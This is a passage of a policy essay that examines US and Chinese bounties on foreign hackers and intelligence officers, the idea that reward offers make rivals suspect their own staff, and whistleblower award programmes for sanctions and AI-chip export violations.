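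Zhang has known since July 2025 that he could be arrested abroad, so he already had good reason to stay in China when the State Department offered $10 million for him 15 months later. Prosecutors seem aware that publicity discourages suspects from travelling. A grand jury indicted three Russians connected with the hosting company Media Land in December 2024, but the Justice Department kept the charges sealed until July 2026, probably in case one of them travelled. Rewards for Justice announced its offer on the day the charges became public.

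Public charges therefore keep people from travelling abroad without leading to their arrest. A contractor who takes holidays in Italy loses more from this than a GRU officer whose government already restricts his trips. The reward adds only the chance that someone will report the officer if he travels anyway.

The 2022 offer for information on six GRU officers revealed no new names. Prosecutors had published them two years earlier, when they charged the men over NotPetya, malware that caused $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to The Record's *US offering $10 million for info on Russian military hackers*. The June 2026 offer could expose people, because the State Department named no one and asked who belonged to the two groups.

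Later offers also went beyond the whereabouts of the people named. The Justice Department said the Unit 29155 reward covered information on the defendants' hacking as well as their locations. The Media Land offer was for information on the three Russians' government contacts and included possible relocation for informants, which suggests that the State Department hoped an insider would come forward.

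Little public evidence shows whether insiders respond to these rewards. CyberScoop reported that a senior FBI cyber official said in September 2022 that the rewards had "born fruit". A month earlier, the State Department had advertised its reward for information on members of Conti, a ransomware gang, on casino chips at a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. Gang members who fall out over money are easier to tempt than an FSB officer's colleagues, who would risk a treason charge.

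Investigators in the Mabna case learned more over time, charging nine people in 2018 and 17 in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Justice Department charges 17 hackers working for IRGC*. The additional names may have come from a paid informant, but eight years of ordinary detective work would explain them just as well.

American officials say they want to deter others. When prosecutors charged three Revolutionary Guards hackers in 2024 over an attempt to influence the US election, the US attorney in Washington said the detailed allegations should be a warning to anyone tempted to try the same, according to the Justice Department.

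The hacking has continued. *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, describes a marked increase in Chinese operations against the United States. *U.S. Targets Russian Cyber Spies With $10M Bounty Over Messaging App Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the two Russian groups had improved their methods and were now tricking victims into handing over the recovery keys to their Signal backups. The offers may still have deterred a few individuals, such as a programmer choosing between a ministry contract and a job that lets him travel. Nobody has measured this, and national totals of hacking operations would not reveal it.

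The intrusions described in the 2026 Mabna charges ended in 2017, just before the first indictment. That timing does not establish success, because prosecutors choose which years to charge and the hackers may have continued.

**Public blame** is the only aim that an offer achieves as soon as the State Department publishes it, without paying anybody. Officials seem to value it, since five of the nine offers in the table came out on the same day as criminal charges. In March 2025, when prosecutors charged Chinese contract hackers and the officials behind them, a Justice Department official said the department was "exposing the Chinese government agents" who directed the attacks, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center. An indictment also exposes them, but a $10 million reward poster is easier to understand and translate.

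### Chinese police rewards

On 15 April 2025, police in Harbin, in north-eastern China, issued a wanted notice with a bounty for three people they said worked for the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. They accused the three of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February (Yuan, 2025, *3 US agents wanted with reward for involving in cyberattacks*). Fortune (2025) reported that the police did not explain how they had obtained the names or where they thought the three were.

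Seven weeks later, police in Guangzhou's Tianhe district offered 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for information leading to the capture of 20 people from Taiwan's military cyber command, and published their photographs and identity card numbers. *Taiwan Bounty*, an analysis from the American research group Jamestown Foundation, notes that Xinhua publicized the notice within two minutes and pointed to a 43-page technical report released the same day. It calls this the first known case of Chinese police pursuing Taiwanese military personnel through law enforcement.

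In October 2025 police in Xiamen offered the same sum for information on 18 alleged members of a Taiwanese psychological warfare unit (Zou, 2025, *Police seek clues on Taiwan's 'warfare brigade'*). The day before, the Ministry of State Security had issued a bounty for three people it described as lieutenant colonels in Taiwan's military intelligence, according to Taipei Times (2025). Later notices went beyond officers, targeting online influencers in November and alleged smugglers in December. In April 2026 Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported that China was increasingly using bounties and wanted notices, according to Asianet Newsable's *China escalates repression of Taiwan with bounties, 'wanted' notices* (2026).

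The accuracy of the notices is doubtful. Taiwan's defence minister said Guangzhou had relied on outdated public sources, including old Facebook profiles, and that two-thirds of the 20 people named had already retired. Taiwan's intelligence chief said many of the photographs and details in the Xiamen notice were wrong, Focus Taiwan reported. Both men had an interest in playing down the leaks, but police who only wanted to make arrests would have had good reason to check the details.

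An American offer of $10 million is about 7,000 times as large as the $1,400 offered by Guangzhou or Xiamen. The American sum might persuade an FSB officer's colleague to take a serious risk, but a Taiwanese sergeant is unlikely to betray his unit for the Chinese one, especially since his government has warned that supplying such information could break its National Security Act, according to Focus Taiwan. The Chinese offers were probably never meant to buy information.

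Police in Quanzhou offered between 50,000 and 250,000 yuan for two Taiwanese influencers, one of them a rapper (Zhang and Hu, 2025, *Bounty issued for 2 wanted 'separatists'*). The upper figure is 25 times the reward for an officer, which is consistent with Beijing setting rewards by how much attention it wants.

The Strategist, the commentary site of an Australian defence think tank, says the notices are legally meaningless outside China but help justify coercion under Chinese law. A scholar quoted in Focus Taiwan's *China's local bounty use shows intimidation with flexibility* thought Beijing had chosen a city police force for the influencers to avoid giving them too much prominence.

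Travel is more dangerous for the Taiwanese than for the Americans. Many Taiwanese have relatives or business on the mainland, and the Institute for the Study of War (2026) cites official figures showing that 385 Taiwanese have gone missing or been detained or restricted there since January 2024. In June 2026 Chinese state security officers in Fujian questioned a serving Taiwanese policeman and a retired one, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan police questioned over critical infrastructure in China* (2026). Nobody has said that either man was on a wanted list, but a retired cyber officer who is on one would run a much larger risk by travelling there.

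### Officers who were doing their jobs

An officer who breaks into a foreign ministry's network is usually obeying the law of his own country. His government chose the target, and he may have had little say in the assignment, but he is the one who can no longer travel once a reward notice names him. His photograph will also stay online after he retires. The Star's *Bounty issued on Taiwan’s military unit for spreading ‘separatist’ ideas* (2025) reports that Taiwan's defence ministry made this point about the Xiamen notice, saying that it was every officer's duty to defend national security.

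American law makes the objection harder to dismiss. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorized work by American intelligence agencies, so an NSA officer doing such work commits no offence under it by breaking into Russian computers, while a GRU officer who breaks into American ones can be wanted for it.

The usual reply is that the offers follow indictments. A grand jury must find probable cause before prosecutors can charge a Russian officer, and prosecutors normally publish detailed allegations that he could contest in court. The Guangzhou police, by contrast, said almost nothing about the attack or the targeted company. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2025) objected to the unverified accusations and the publication of personal data, and said that China had no jurisdiction over Taiwan.

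This reply is partly right, but it describes American practice, not American law. The hacking clause does not require an indictment, and the State Department made its June 2026 offer for people it had not identified. A grand jury also hears only the prosecution's side. Most important, an indictment shows that there is reason to think the officer broke American law, which is true of almost any foreign spy who hacks an American network. An indictment therefore answers the objection that the offers are arbitrary, but not the objection that they punish ordinary state service.

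A better defence depends on what the officers did. NotPetya wrecked the computers of companies around the world. The three Iranians named in September 2022 allegedly tried to extort money from a domestic violence shelter, and some of their other victims were in Iran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Offers $10 Million Reward for Information on 3 Iranians*. It is hard to call that lawful service to any state. But the four Iranians in the April 2024 offer allegedly targeted the State Department, the Treasury and defence contractors, and the Russian groups sought the messages of officials and soldiers. These are normal targets for a spy, and American agencies pursue similar ones abroad.

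If the State Department limited bounties on named people to hackers who destroy systems or extort money, it could defend all of them on the same ground, and China would find it harder to present its own notices as equivalent. In one of those notices, the Xiamen police sought 18 people for spreading "separatist" messages. But the United States would have to drop offers like the one for Zhang, whom it accuses of stealing research on COVID-19.

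It is not clear that the American offers led to the Chinese ones. The Jamestown Foundation traces the Guangzhou notice to Hong Kong's earlier offers of HK$1 million each for 19 exiled activists. The Harbin notice looks more like a reply in kind, since it names officers, accuses them of a computer attack and offers a reward, but the Chinese police have not said they were copying anyone.

These rewards affect the people they name unequally. The three alleged NSA employees can avoid China and the countries likely to hand them over. A retired Taiwanese officer whose parents live in Fujian may never be able to visit them safely again. A Russian officer's location can be put to more dangerous use while his country is at war, so offering to pay for it comes closer to the wartime ban on putting a price on an enemy's head, even though the United States asks only for information.

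## Whether reward offers work by making a rival suspect its own people

When one government advertises for informants inside another's weapons program, the second has to ask whether any of its own people have replied. Some military planners and analysts have argued that this doubt can do more damage than the tips themselves. The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists in the program hear of the offer, or at least the security officers who watch them do.
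2. Their government cannot find out who has answered.
3. It therefore screens its staff more harshly, limits their travel and foreign contacts, and moves people it distrusts off sensitive work.
4. The program loses more from these measures than it gains in security.

If all four hold, the offer works even when nobody claims the money, and the advertiser pays only for the advertisement.

Reward offers easily reach a rival's security officers. Press TV was attacking the November 2026 offer on Iran's nuclear program within two days. Answers sent over Signal or Tor are also hard to trace. The idea is weakest in assuming that the offer adds to the government's suspicion, because a state that already assumes foreign spies are trying to recruit its scientists learns little from it.

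### The case from the Korean War

Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, made this argument in September 1953, just after the North Korean pilot No Kum-sok landed his MiG-15 near Seoul. Radford wanted to confirm that the $100,000 offer still stood. President Eisenhower's national security adviser, Cutler (1953), recorded Radford's reasoning in *Memorandum in re Surrendered MIG* that the Soviets would then not know "which, if any, of their pilots can hereafter be relied upon". Eisenhower was unconvinced. He doubted that more pilots would come, and he saw a psychological advantage in offering to return the plane, which would suggest that the United States didn't need it.

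A British military paper of 1958, reproduced in Herbert Friedman's article *Operation Moolah*, described the offer as mainly an attempt to make the enemy screen his pilots and reject some good ones. Its figures seem to show that the offer worked. Communist pilots stayed on the ground for the first eight days after it was made. Over the 90 days before the armistice, American fighters shot down 13.6 percent of the MiGs they met, up from 4.4 percent in the previous 90 days. The American commander credited psychological warfare and his own pilots equally.

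Even half is probably too much. Weather may have caused the eight-day pause. American flight records for those days would help settle that, because bad weather would have grounded many American planes too. The Americans had also begun to wait near the MiGs' airfields and shoot them down during takeoff or landing, which would raise any air force's losses, however much it trusted its pilots.

No's record is another problem. He was vice chairman of his battalion's Communist Party organisation, had two medals, and publicly denounced comrades for not hating the enemy enough. A commander who wanted only politically reliable pilots to fly would have chosen him.

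### Twenty innocent suspects for two informants

Suppose a weapons program employs 2,000 scientists, two of them informants, and its security service mistakenly flags 1 percent of innocent people. The service will flag about 20 innocent scientists and at most two informants, so at best about one suspect in eleven is guilty. If there are no informants, it will still flag about 20 people. Clearing them all would not prove that nobody had answered the reward offer, since an informant might have passed the screening.

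An offer matters only if it makes the service behave differently. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which the service responds by lowering its threshold for suspicion, so it flags 3 percent of innocent staff and is more likely to flag an informant. Each innocent suspect loses six months of work, and new rules on phones, visitors and travel take up one hour of everyone's 40-hour week. All the numbers are invented.

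| | Before the offer | After the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent scientists flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Chance of flagging each informant | 30% | 60% |
| Informants flagged, on average | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Work lost to suspensions | 10 person-years | 30 person-years |
| Work lost to new rules | None | 50 person-years |

The offer reduces the program's work by 70 person-years, or 3.5 percent of a year's total, which delays it by about two weeks a year. Most of the delay comes from the small burden on everyone, so it would remain even if the government tightened its rules without suspending any suspects. The offer also doubles the advertiser's chance of losing each informant it has. A two-week delay would be a small gain compared with the loss of an informant who knows where a stock of uranium is.

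The average could understate the harm, because a program may depend on a few dozen people whose skills are hard to replace. Screening may also flag these people more often than others if it treats foreign friends, foreign languages and travel as warning signs. A physicist who has worked abroad is more likely to have all three, and may also be the only person who knows how to fix a particular technical problem.

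### What the hunt for moles did to the CIA

The CIA has documented this kind of damage inside its own ranks. James Angleton, who ran its counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, became convinced in the 1960s that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had placed several moles in the agency. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011), an article in the CIA's internal journal, describes what followed.

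Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, at first knew of only one mole, code-named Sasha. Angleton arranged for him to read CIA personnel files. In October 1964 Golitsyn named five staff members as moles and told the agency's director that there might be 30. Apart from the Sasha lead, he based these accusations on the files and on his ideas about how the KGB worked, not on anything he had learned as a KGB officer. The FBI agreed about only one of the five, Igor Orlov, who was Sasha. Orlov had stopped working for the CIA in 1961, three years before the formal hunt began.

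According to Time's *Stalking The Red Intruders*, the hunt put about 40 officers in the Soviet Division under suspicion and 14 under serious investigation, on grounds as thin as Russian origin or a surname that began with K. The CIA needed these officers for its work against the Soviet Union. Peter Karlow resigned under pressure in 1963, although the FBI had concluded that he was not Sasha. Richard Kovich's career stalled. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family.

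Angleton came to believe that virtually every major Soviet defector or volunteer was a KGB plant. The CIA held one of them, Yuriy Nosenko, for more than three years, much of it in near-total isolation, before its security office judged him genuine in 1968.

*Of Moles and Molehunters* (Cram, 1993) names two moles who penetrated the CIA in Angleton's time, one working for Czechoslovakia and one for China. Angleton, who had concentrated on the KGB, caught neither. The suspicion also spread to Canada, where the police security service dismissed Leslie James Bennett in 1972 without substantial evidence, even though he had passed his polygraph tests.

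How much the CIA lost is still in dispute. Royden reported that veterans described operations against the Soviet Union as paralysed for a time. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, the CIA historian Robarge (2009) considered the claim that Angleton shut those operations down exaggerated or unprovable, though he agreed that the hunt had damaged the agency more than Sasha had. The case of Dimitriy Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence colonel, supports Robarge's caution. Angleton thought Polyakov was a double agent, but the CIA kept working with him in Asia in the 1960s and 1970s and valued his reports highly.

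A defector's theories, not a reward offer, started all of this, along with real Soviet successes such as the recruitment of Kim Philby, a British officer and friend of Angleton's who turned out to be a KGB agent. Angleton also had unusual power, and it took a new director to remove him. The case is good evidence for the fourth premise, that suspicion can do an organisation more harm than a spy does, but much weaker evidence that an advertisement could create such suspicion.

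### The CIA's public appeals to foreign officials

The CIA has tested that question more recently. In October 2024 it extended its online appeals for informants to China, Iran and North Korea, according to Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025). In May 2025 it released two short films in Mandarin, one about a senior official who watches colleagues disappear in purges and the other about a younger official with no prospects. It released a video with contact instructions in January 2026, as StratNews Global's *U.S. Spy Agency Goes Public With Mandarin Outreach* reported, and one aimed at Chinese officers a month later. Fortune (2026) reported that the agency posted instructions in Persian on 24 February 2026, four days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

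The CIA's Mandarin films were invitations rather than reward offers, but they should make China suspect its own people in the same way. A CIA spokesperson told Denver7 that the films were meant for people in advanced science, the military and cyber technology, among other fields. American officials describe the purpose as recruitment, and the idea that suspicion is itself useful comes from outside commentators. The Diplomat's *The CIA Is Making a New Push to Recruit Chinese Officials* (2025) predicted that China would hunt harder for spies and frighten its officials more, and noted that some analysts thought this would help the United States by making those officials more discontented.

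Radford wanted the enemy to stop trusting good pilots, whereas these analysts expect frightened officials to become easier to recruit. The two effects could work against each other, because an official who is angrier at his government but more closely watched may want to send a message and have no safe way to do it.

China's public response offers little evidence about either effect. *China denounces CIA recruitment of Chinese officials* (Zhou, 2025) reports that Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, promised in May 2025 to crack down on infiltration and sabotage. CBS News quoted him making nearly the same promise in February 2026. An analyst quoted in Time's *CIA Videos Seek to Recruit CCP Spies* expected more domestic crackdowns, but the same article described campaigns against corruption and spying that had already purged officials of all ranks. The first film used those purges as its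 plot, so the CIA was appealing to fear that Xi Jinping's government had already created.

The appeals can also increase distrust on the American side. The Diplomat expected China's Ministry of State Security to send false volunteers to mislead the CIA. Public invitations therefore give American officers more reason to doubt the people who accept them. Similar doubts led Angleton to reject genuine sources.

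### Executions in Iran

Iran's government has treated suspected informants far more harshly than the CIA treated its staff. Between August and October 2026, Iran's judiciary announced the executions of at least four men for working with Israeli intelligence.

On 3 August 2026 Iran hanged Omid Behzad and Pouria Safvat. The judiciary's news agency, Mizan, accused them of sending Israel coordinates and images of military, police and security sites during both the 12-day war of June 2025 and the 40 days of heavy fighting in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Iran executes 2 men convicted of collaborating with Israel's Mossad* (2026). Ynet's *Iran executes 2 men accused of spying for Mossad* (2026) noted that nobody could independently verify the accusations. In September Iran hanged Hossein Pedaran, whom it accused of revealing missile sites in Isfahan province that Israel then bombed, according to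 Xinhua's *Iran executes man convicted of spying for Israel* (2026). In October it executed Ali-Sina Mostafavi, who was accused of cooperating with Israeli intelligence, according to APA's *Person accused of cooperating with Israeli intelligence executed in Iran* (2026).

These four are part of a larger number. *Iran Executes Two Men Convicted of Spying for Israel* (2026), an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat, said that Iran had increased executions since the war began in February and that many of those convicted faced charges of spying for Israel. In August, RFE/RL's *Iran Hangs Two It Claims 'Spied' For Israel As Execution Surge Continues* found no sign that the pace was slowing.

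All four men died before the State Department published its nuclear offer on 6 November, so the offer cannot have caused their deaths. It probably also added little to Iran's existing suspicion. Iran was already looking for spies as hard as it could, or close to it, and bombs that hit secret missile sites are much stronger evidence of informants than a post on X. This weakens the argument that rewards work by creating suspicion in the case where the United States has offered the most money for nuclear information.

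### Telling the offer's effect from repression that would have happened anyway

A rise in arrests after November would not by itself show that the offer had any effect, because the war could explain it. A better test would compare the people the offer covers with similar people it leaves out.

Iran's missile engineers are a reasonable comparison group because they face the same war and security services, but the offer concerns nuclear work. Suppose arrests of nuclear staff rose from four a month before the offer to nine a month after it, while arrests of missile engineers rose from six to eight. The increase among missile engineers suggests that arrests of nuclear staff would have risen by about two a month anyway, so the offer might account for three of the five extra arrests.

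That estimate would still be shaky. President Trump was threatening nuclear sites in the same week, which gave Iran a separate reason to watch nuclear staff. The numbers would be small, and Iran announces only the cases it wants known. If Iran also locked down both groups in response to the offer, the comparison would miss the effect.

Charges that mention the State Department's Signal or Telegram accounts would be more direct evidence, but a prosecutor who wanted to jail a scientist for other reasons could also mention those accounts. Travel bans, cancelled conference visits and sudden changes of job title may be more useful, because officials have less reason to stage them. Foreign colleagues would notice some of them.

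Even a clear rise in suspicion would not prove that the program had slowed. Proving that would require knowing how much enriched uranium or how many centrifuges Iran would otherwise have made, and inspectors cannot currently count the centrifuges it has.

### Who bears the cost

The people who suffer most from this strategy are innocent. In the example of 2,000 scientists, at least 20 of the 22 suspects have done nothing for the foreign state. A government that offers rewards to get tips can call that harm a side effect, but one that offers them to create suspicion cannot, because it benefits only when its rival distrusts loyal people. If the rival caught only real informants, its program would lose two scientists and carry on. Where spying is punishable by death, the government offering the reward would be counting on its rival to make mistakes in capital cases.

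The strategy also conflicts with the offer's stated purpose. An insider needs a phone, some privacy and perhaps a trip abroad to make contact safely, and a frightened security service takes these away first. Governments can also reward citizens who report foreign recruiters, which makes it dangerous for an insider to trust colleagues. The United States could then slow Iran's nuclear program slightly but have no source inside it who could say where the uranium is.

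A public offer also helps a government justify repression it already wants. Press TV called the American scheme "recruiting accomplices for crime" in a headline, which portrays anyone who answers it as a party to attacks on Iran. UnHerd argued that the CIA films aimed at China might win recruits, but would damage relations and seem to confirm the leadership's fear that Washington wants to overthrow it. A security chief can now use the films to argue for more power.

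The advertiser could reduce the harm by asking for more specific information. The November offer was so broad that Iran could suspect almost anyone in the program. An offer for the location of one workshop would cast suspicion on far fewer people, but it would also direct Iranian investigators to the few dozen who know the address, including the informant.

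## Awards paid from fines for sanctions and export-control violations

The State Department can pay a reward for almost any useful fact about Iran's nuclear program, which is partly why the rewards make so many people there suspects. A percentage award covers much less, because the US government pays it from money it has collected from someone who broke a particular law.

Congress took the idea from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, which has run such a program since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald 2025) describes one of its best-known cases, in which insiders at the brokerage Merrill Lynch reported that the firm was using billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. Merrill paid $415 million in 2016 to settle the case, and two years later the SEC awarded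 three anonymous whistleblowers a combined $83 million, a fifth of that sum. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion. Each award is 10 to 30 percent of a penalty, so the penalties totaled somewhere between $7 billion and $22 billion.

A penalty also helps confirm that the tip was true. Merrill would not have admitted wrongdoing and paid $415 million over an invented story, whereas the State Department may have to pay for the address of an Iranian workshop that nobody can visit. But Merrill was an American firm with plenty of money and a regulator that could examine its books. People who evade sanctions often deliberately set up foreign companies with little money and no regulator that can examine their books.

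### The Treasury's program

Congress created the program run by FinCEN, the Treasury's money-laundering bureau, in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. At first the program covered only the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. Awards were capped at 30 percent with no minimum, and FinCEN could not pay them until Congress appropriated the money. In December 2022 Congress extended the program to the laws behind most US sanctions and set a minimum award of 10 percent. It also created a fund that pays awards from penalties, so FinCEN no longer needs a yearly appropriation to pay informants.

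The program now covers more than trade with Iran or North Korea. The sanctions laws are also the legal basis for a Treasury rule that restricts American investment in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI in certain rival countries. An employee of an American fund that had secretly invested in a Chinese AI company could therefore qualify for an award. Congress passed a new statute for the investment rule in December 2025, so it is unclear whether the program will continue to cover the rule.

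Individuals of any nationality can claim awards, but companies cannot. FinCEN's draft rule of April 2026 would also exclude foreign officials who acquired their information in the normal course of their jobs, which the law did not require. FinCEN feared that paying them would look like interference in other countries' sovereignty and make foreign governments less willing to help American investigators. The State Department's statute instead excludes officials who hand over information as part of their duties, so a clerk in Iran's trade ministry who copied invoices at work could earn a State Department reward but not a FinCEN award. The draft does not mention state-owned companies, so a clerk at a state shipping line might qualify unless FinCEN decided that the line was a government agency.

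Someone who took part in the scheme can still claim an award unless a court convicts him of a related crime. He gets no immunity, and FinCEN's calculation would exclude any money that he himself had paid.

An informant in Dubai would send his tip through an online portal, keep good records and answer investigators' questions, but nobody would have to tell him whether they had opened a case. After a settlement, or a judgment that had survived all appeals, the Treasury would post a notice on its website. He would then have 90 days to apply for an award, and he would lose it if he missed the notice. He could appeal to an American court if FinCEN refused him, but not over the size of the award. The size is fairly predictable for penalties of up to $50 million, because FinCEN would presume an award of the full 30 percent.

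An informant who applies through a lawyer can stay anonymous until just before payment. His identity could still be revealed, because a defendant in a criminal trial has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him, and FinCEN could share the informant's identity with foreign police.

FinCEN has accepted tips since May 2021. Public comments on the draft rule closed on 1 June 2026, and FinCEN does not appear to have issued a final rule or paid an award by early December. People who have already applied for an award will have to reapply once the rule takes effect. From 2021 to 2024 FinCEN received about 87 new tips a year on all subjects, and only about 3 percent of tips had led to an application. FinCEN expects the number of tips to at least double when the rule is final. The low number of tips so far is a poor measure of how many people would respond to a working program,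 because potential tipsters have not yet seen FinCEN pay anyone.

The bureau has kept advertising for tips in the meantime. Newsroom America, a news site, lists a September 2026 bulletin in which FinCEN asked for tips about people who help Iran's proxies and facilitators break sanctions, and mentioned possible awards. In November FinCEN identified about $14.7 billion of possibly Iran-linked transactions between January 2025 and August 2026. The largest route was from China to the United Arab Emirates.

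### Frozen money, forfeited money and fines

A bank clerk in Dubai who exposed one of those networks might earn less than expected, because FinCEN would count fines and settlements but not money that the Treasury had frozen or a court had ordered forfeited. It would also exclude anything that went to the federal fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism, which takes a share of the penalties in cases involving Iran and North Korea. The amount in a press release may therefore be much larger than the amount FinCEN uses to calculate the award.

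Suppose the clerk's tip lets prosecutors seize $30 million from an Iranian front company, and the Treasury fines a careless bank $4 million for handling the money. FinCEN's award would be a share of the $4 million fine, at most $1.2 million. If the front company had deceived the bank so well that it was not at fault, there might be no fine and therefore no award, however much the tip had helped seize. The State Department's fixed-sum offers on North Korea avoid this problem because they pay for disrupting the flow of money.

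The Justice Department pays awards from forfeitures instead. Its Criminal Division started a pilot award program for reports of corporate crime in August 2024 and expanded it in May 2025 to cover more offences, including sanctions offences by or through companies. FinCEN notes that the pilot bases its awards solely on the forfeited amount, so the clerk could ask the Justice Department for part of the $30 million and FinCEN for part of the $4 million.

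| Scheme | Position in late 2026 | The award is a share of | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN program | Accepting tips under a draft rule | Fines and settlements above $1 million | Frozen and forfeited property |
| Justice Department pilot | Operating | Forfeited property | Fines |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate only | Export-control fines | Seized goods |

All three would make an informant wait for payment. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a separate program that pays $10,000 to $30,000 once a tip leads to criminal charges, and noted that most government award programs pay only after the forfeiture and appeals are over. People who take the early payment can still receive a larger award later. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) limits the program to health care fraud and fraud on government programs, so it does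 not cover sanctions. An early payment would be more useful to a freight agent in Dalian, who might have to leave his job and his country years before an American court finished with the case.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Smuggling AI chips is mainly a breach of export controls, which the Commerce Department enforces through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* explains that FinCEN can pay for a tip about smuggling only if the Treasury or the Justice Department also wins a penalty. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank that has campaigned for the bill, and Grunewald works there.) If BIS alone fines a distributor, the informant gets nothing. If the Treasury also penalises the distributor's bank based on the same tip, FinCEN can count the BIS fine when it calculates the award.

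BIS needs the information. IAPS estimates that smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips into China. In mid-2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The largest known breach was discovered only because TechInsights, a private research firm, examined a chip from the Chinese company Huawei and found signs that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made it. By then TSMC had shipped millions of these chips.

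Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it on 20 May 2026. The Senate-passed text has the same 10 to 30 percent award range as the House version but not its $1 million threshold, so a $500,000 fine, once collected, could lead to an award of $50,000 to $150,000.

Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would have to open a formal investigation if it was. Unlike FinCEN, it would also have to update the informant at least every 90 days, though the updates could leave out anything sensitive, including whether an investigation existed. The bill sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

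An informant must submit the information under penalty of perjury to receive an award. He may also report anonymously, but the bill does not explain how an anonymous person would swear an oath. FinCEN's draft handles a similar problem by having the informant sign a form that his lawyer keeps until FinCEN asks for it, and Commerce could do the same.

Awards under the chip bill would also be less certain than FinCEN's. The bill provides only that the Secretary of Commerce "may" pay one, while FinCEN must by law pay people who qualify. The bill gives informants no right to appeal the decision.

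The bill would disqualify informants who are on the Treasury's sanctions list or either of two Commerce lists, the Denied Persons List and the Entity List. Huawei is on the Entity List, but a buyer in its purchasing department could claim an award unless one of the lists named him personally. Unlike FinCEN's program, the bill does not exclude foreign officials, although an award to a Chinese official would carry the same diplomatic risks whichever department paid it.

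Like the House version, the Senate's text disqualifies information that the informant obtained by breaking American criminal law but does not address foreign law. FinCEN's draft has the same gap, although it recognizes foreign rules that protect communications between lawyers and clients. IAPS suggested that the bill's exceptions for compliance staff should not cover criminally obtained information, but the Senate passed the broader wording.

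The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. It still needed a vote in the House or a place in the annual defense act, to which Congress often attaches smaller bills, as it did with FinCEN's program. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 act, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. In November negotiators were discussing adding a different chip bill, the Chip Security Act, which would require safeguards such as location checks on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. It is unclear whether negotiators also meant to include the awards. If the House does not act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to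 reintroduce the bill.

### What a $100 million shipment could pay

BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction. If a distributor sells $100 million of AI chips that illegally end up in China, the maximum fine is $200 million, and an award of 10 to 30 percent of that fine would be $20 million to $60 million.

Actual fines can be far below the maximum. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over about $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, roughly 27 cents per dollar of goods. The table applies that rate and some less favourable outcomes to the same $100 million shipment.

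| Outcome | Fine collected | Award |
|---|---|---|
| BIS imposes and collects the maximum | $200 million | $20 million to $60 million |
| The distributor settles at Seagate's rate | $27 million | $2.7 million to $8.2 million |
| The violator is a small reseller with $2 million within reach | $2 million | $200,000 to $600,000 |
| The reseller closes and moves its money | Nothing | Nothing |
| Officials seize the chips but fine nobody | Nothing | Nothing |

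The last row may reflect a drafting error. The bill's opening provision describes a program to reward information that leads to fines or to the forfeiture of goods, but the clauses on eligibility and amounts mention only fines. A dock worker whose tip led BIS to seize a container of chips might therefore receive nothing if no fine followed.

Evidence that the seller knew where the chips were going may be worth more to an informant than the location of the chips. According to Grunewald, BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil fines without such evidence. A compliance officer who notices that several buyers share a phone number has found a smuggling network. BIS can probably fine the seller if he also has an email in which a sales director tells colleagues to ignore the shared number.

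The percentage also gives informants a reason to wait. Someone who reported a smuggling ring after its first $10 million of chips could receive at most $6 million, which is 30 percent of a $20 million fine. If he waited until the ring had moved $100 million, even the minimum award on the maximum fine would be $20 million. Under the bill, the Secretary considers timeliness only when choosing a figure between 10 and 30 percent, so the reduction for delay can't outweigh a tenfold increase in the fine. The main reason to report early is that a colleague might do it first, since awards are only for information the government does not already have. This is a serious weakness in a policy meant to keep chips out of China, and a cap on awards to people who delayed would reduce it.

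A more familiar worry is that people will stage violations to collect awards. Grunewald argues convincingly that conspirators would lose money, since a violation that brought them a $10 million fine would earn an award of at most $3 million. An employee could profit by luring his employer into a breach, but Grunewald knew of no such case in other award programs.

BIS officials could also have a financial motive, because after paying awards the bureau could spend the rest of the fines from whistleblower cases on enforcement more generally. IAPS warned that this might tempt BIS to pursue unjust penalties. The Senate's text reduces the temptation a little by sending any money left at the end of each year to the Treasury.

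### Violators with nothing to collect

BIS has collected a median of $29 million a year in civil and criminal penalties since the 2011 fiscal year, according to IAPS. A single $200 million fine would be about seven times that. Large fines happen, and one year's total passed $1 billion, but they require a violator with money that American authorities can reach.

Chip smuggling often goes through small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. A reseller with no American office can ignore a BIS fine unless its own government helps collect it, and it may not have enough money to pay. IAPS and Grunewald reply that many companies in the supply chain are large, and that foreign firms often have American assets, customers or bank accounts. Their best example is TSMC. If its fine reached the reported $1 billion, an insider who had exposed the breach could have received up to $300 million.

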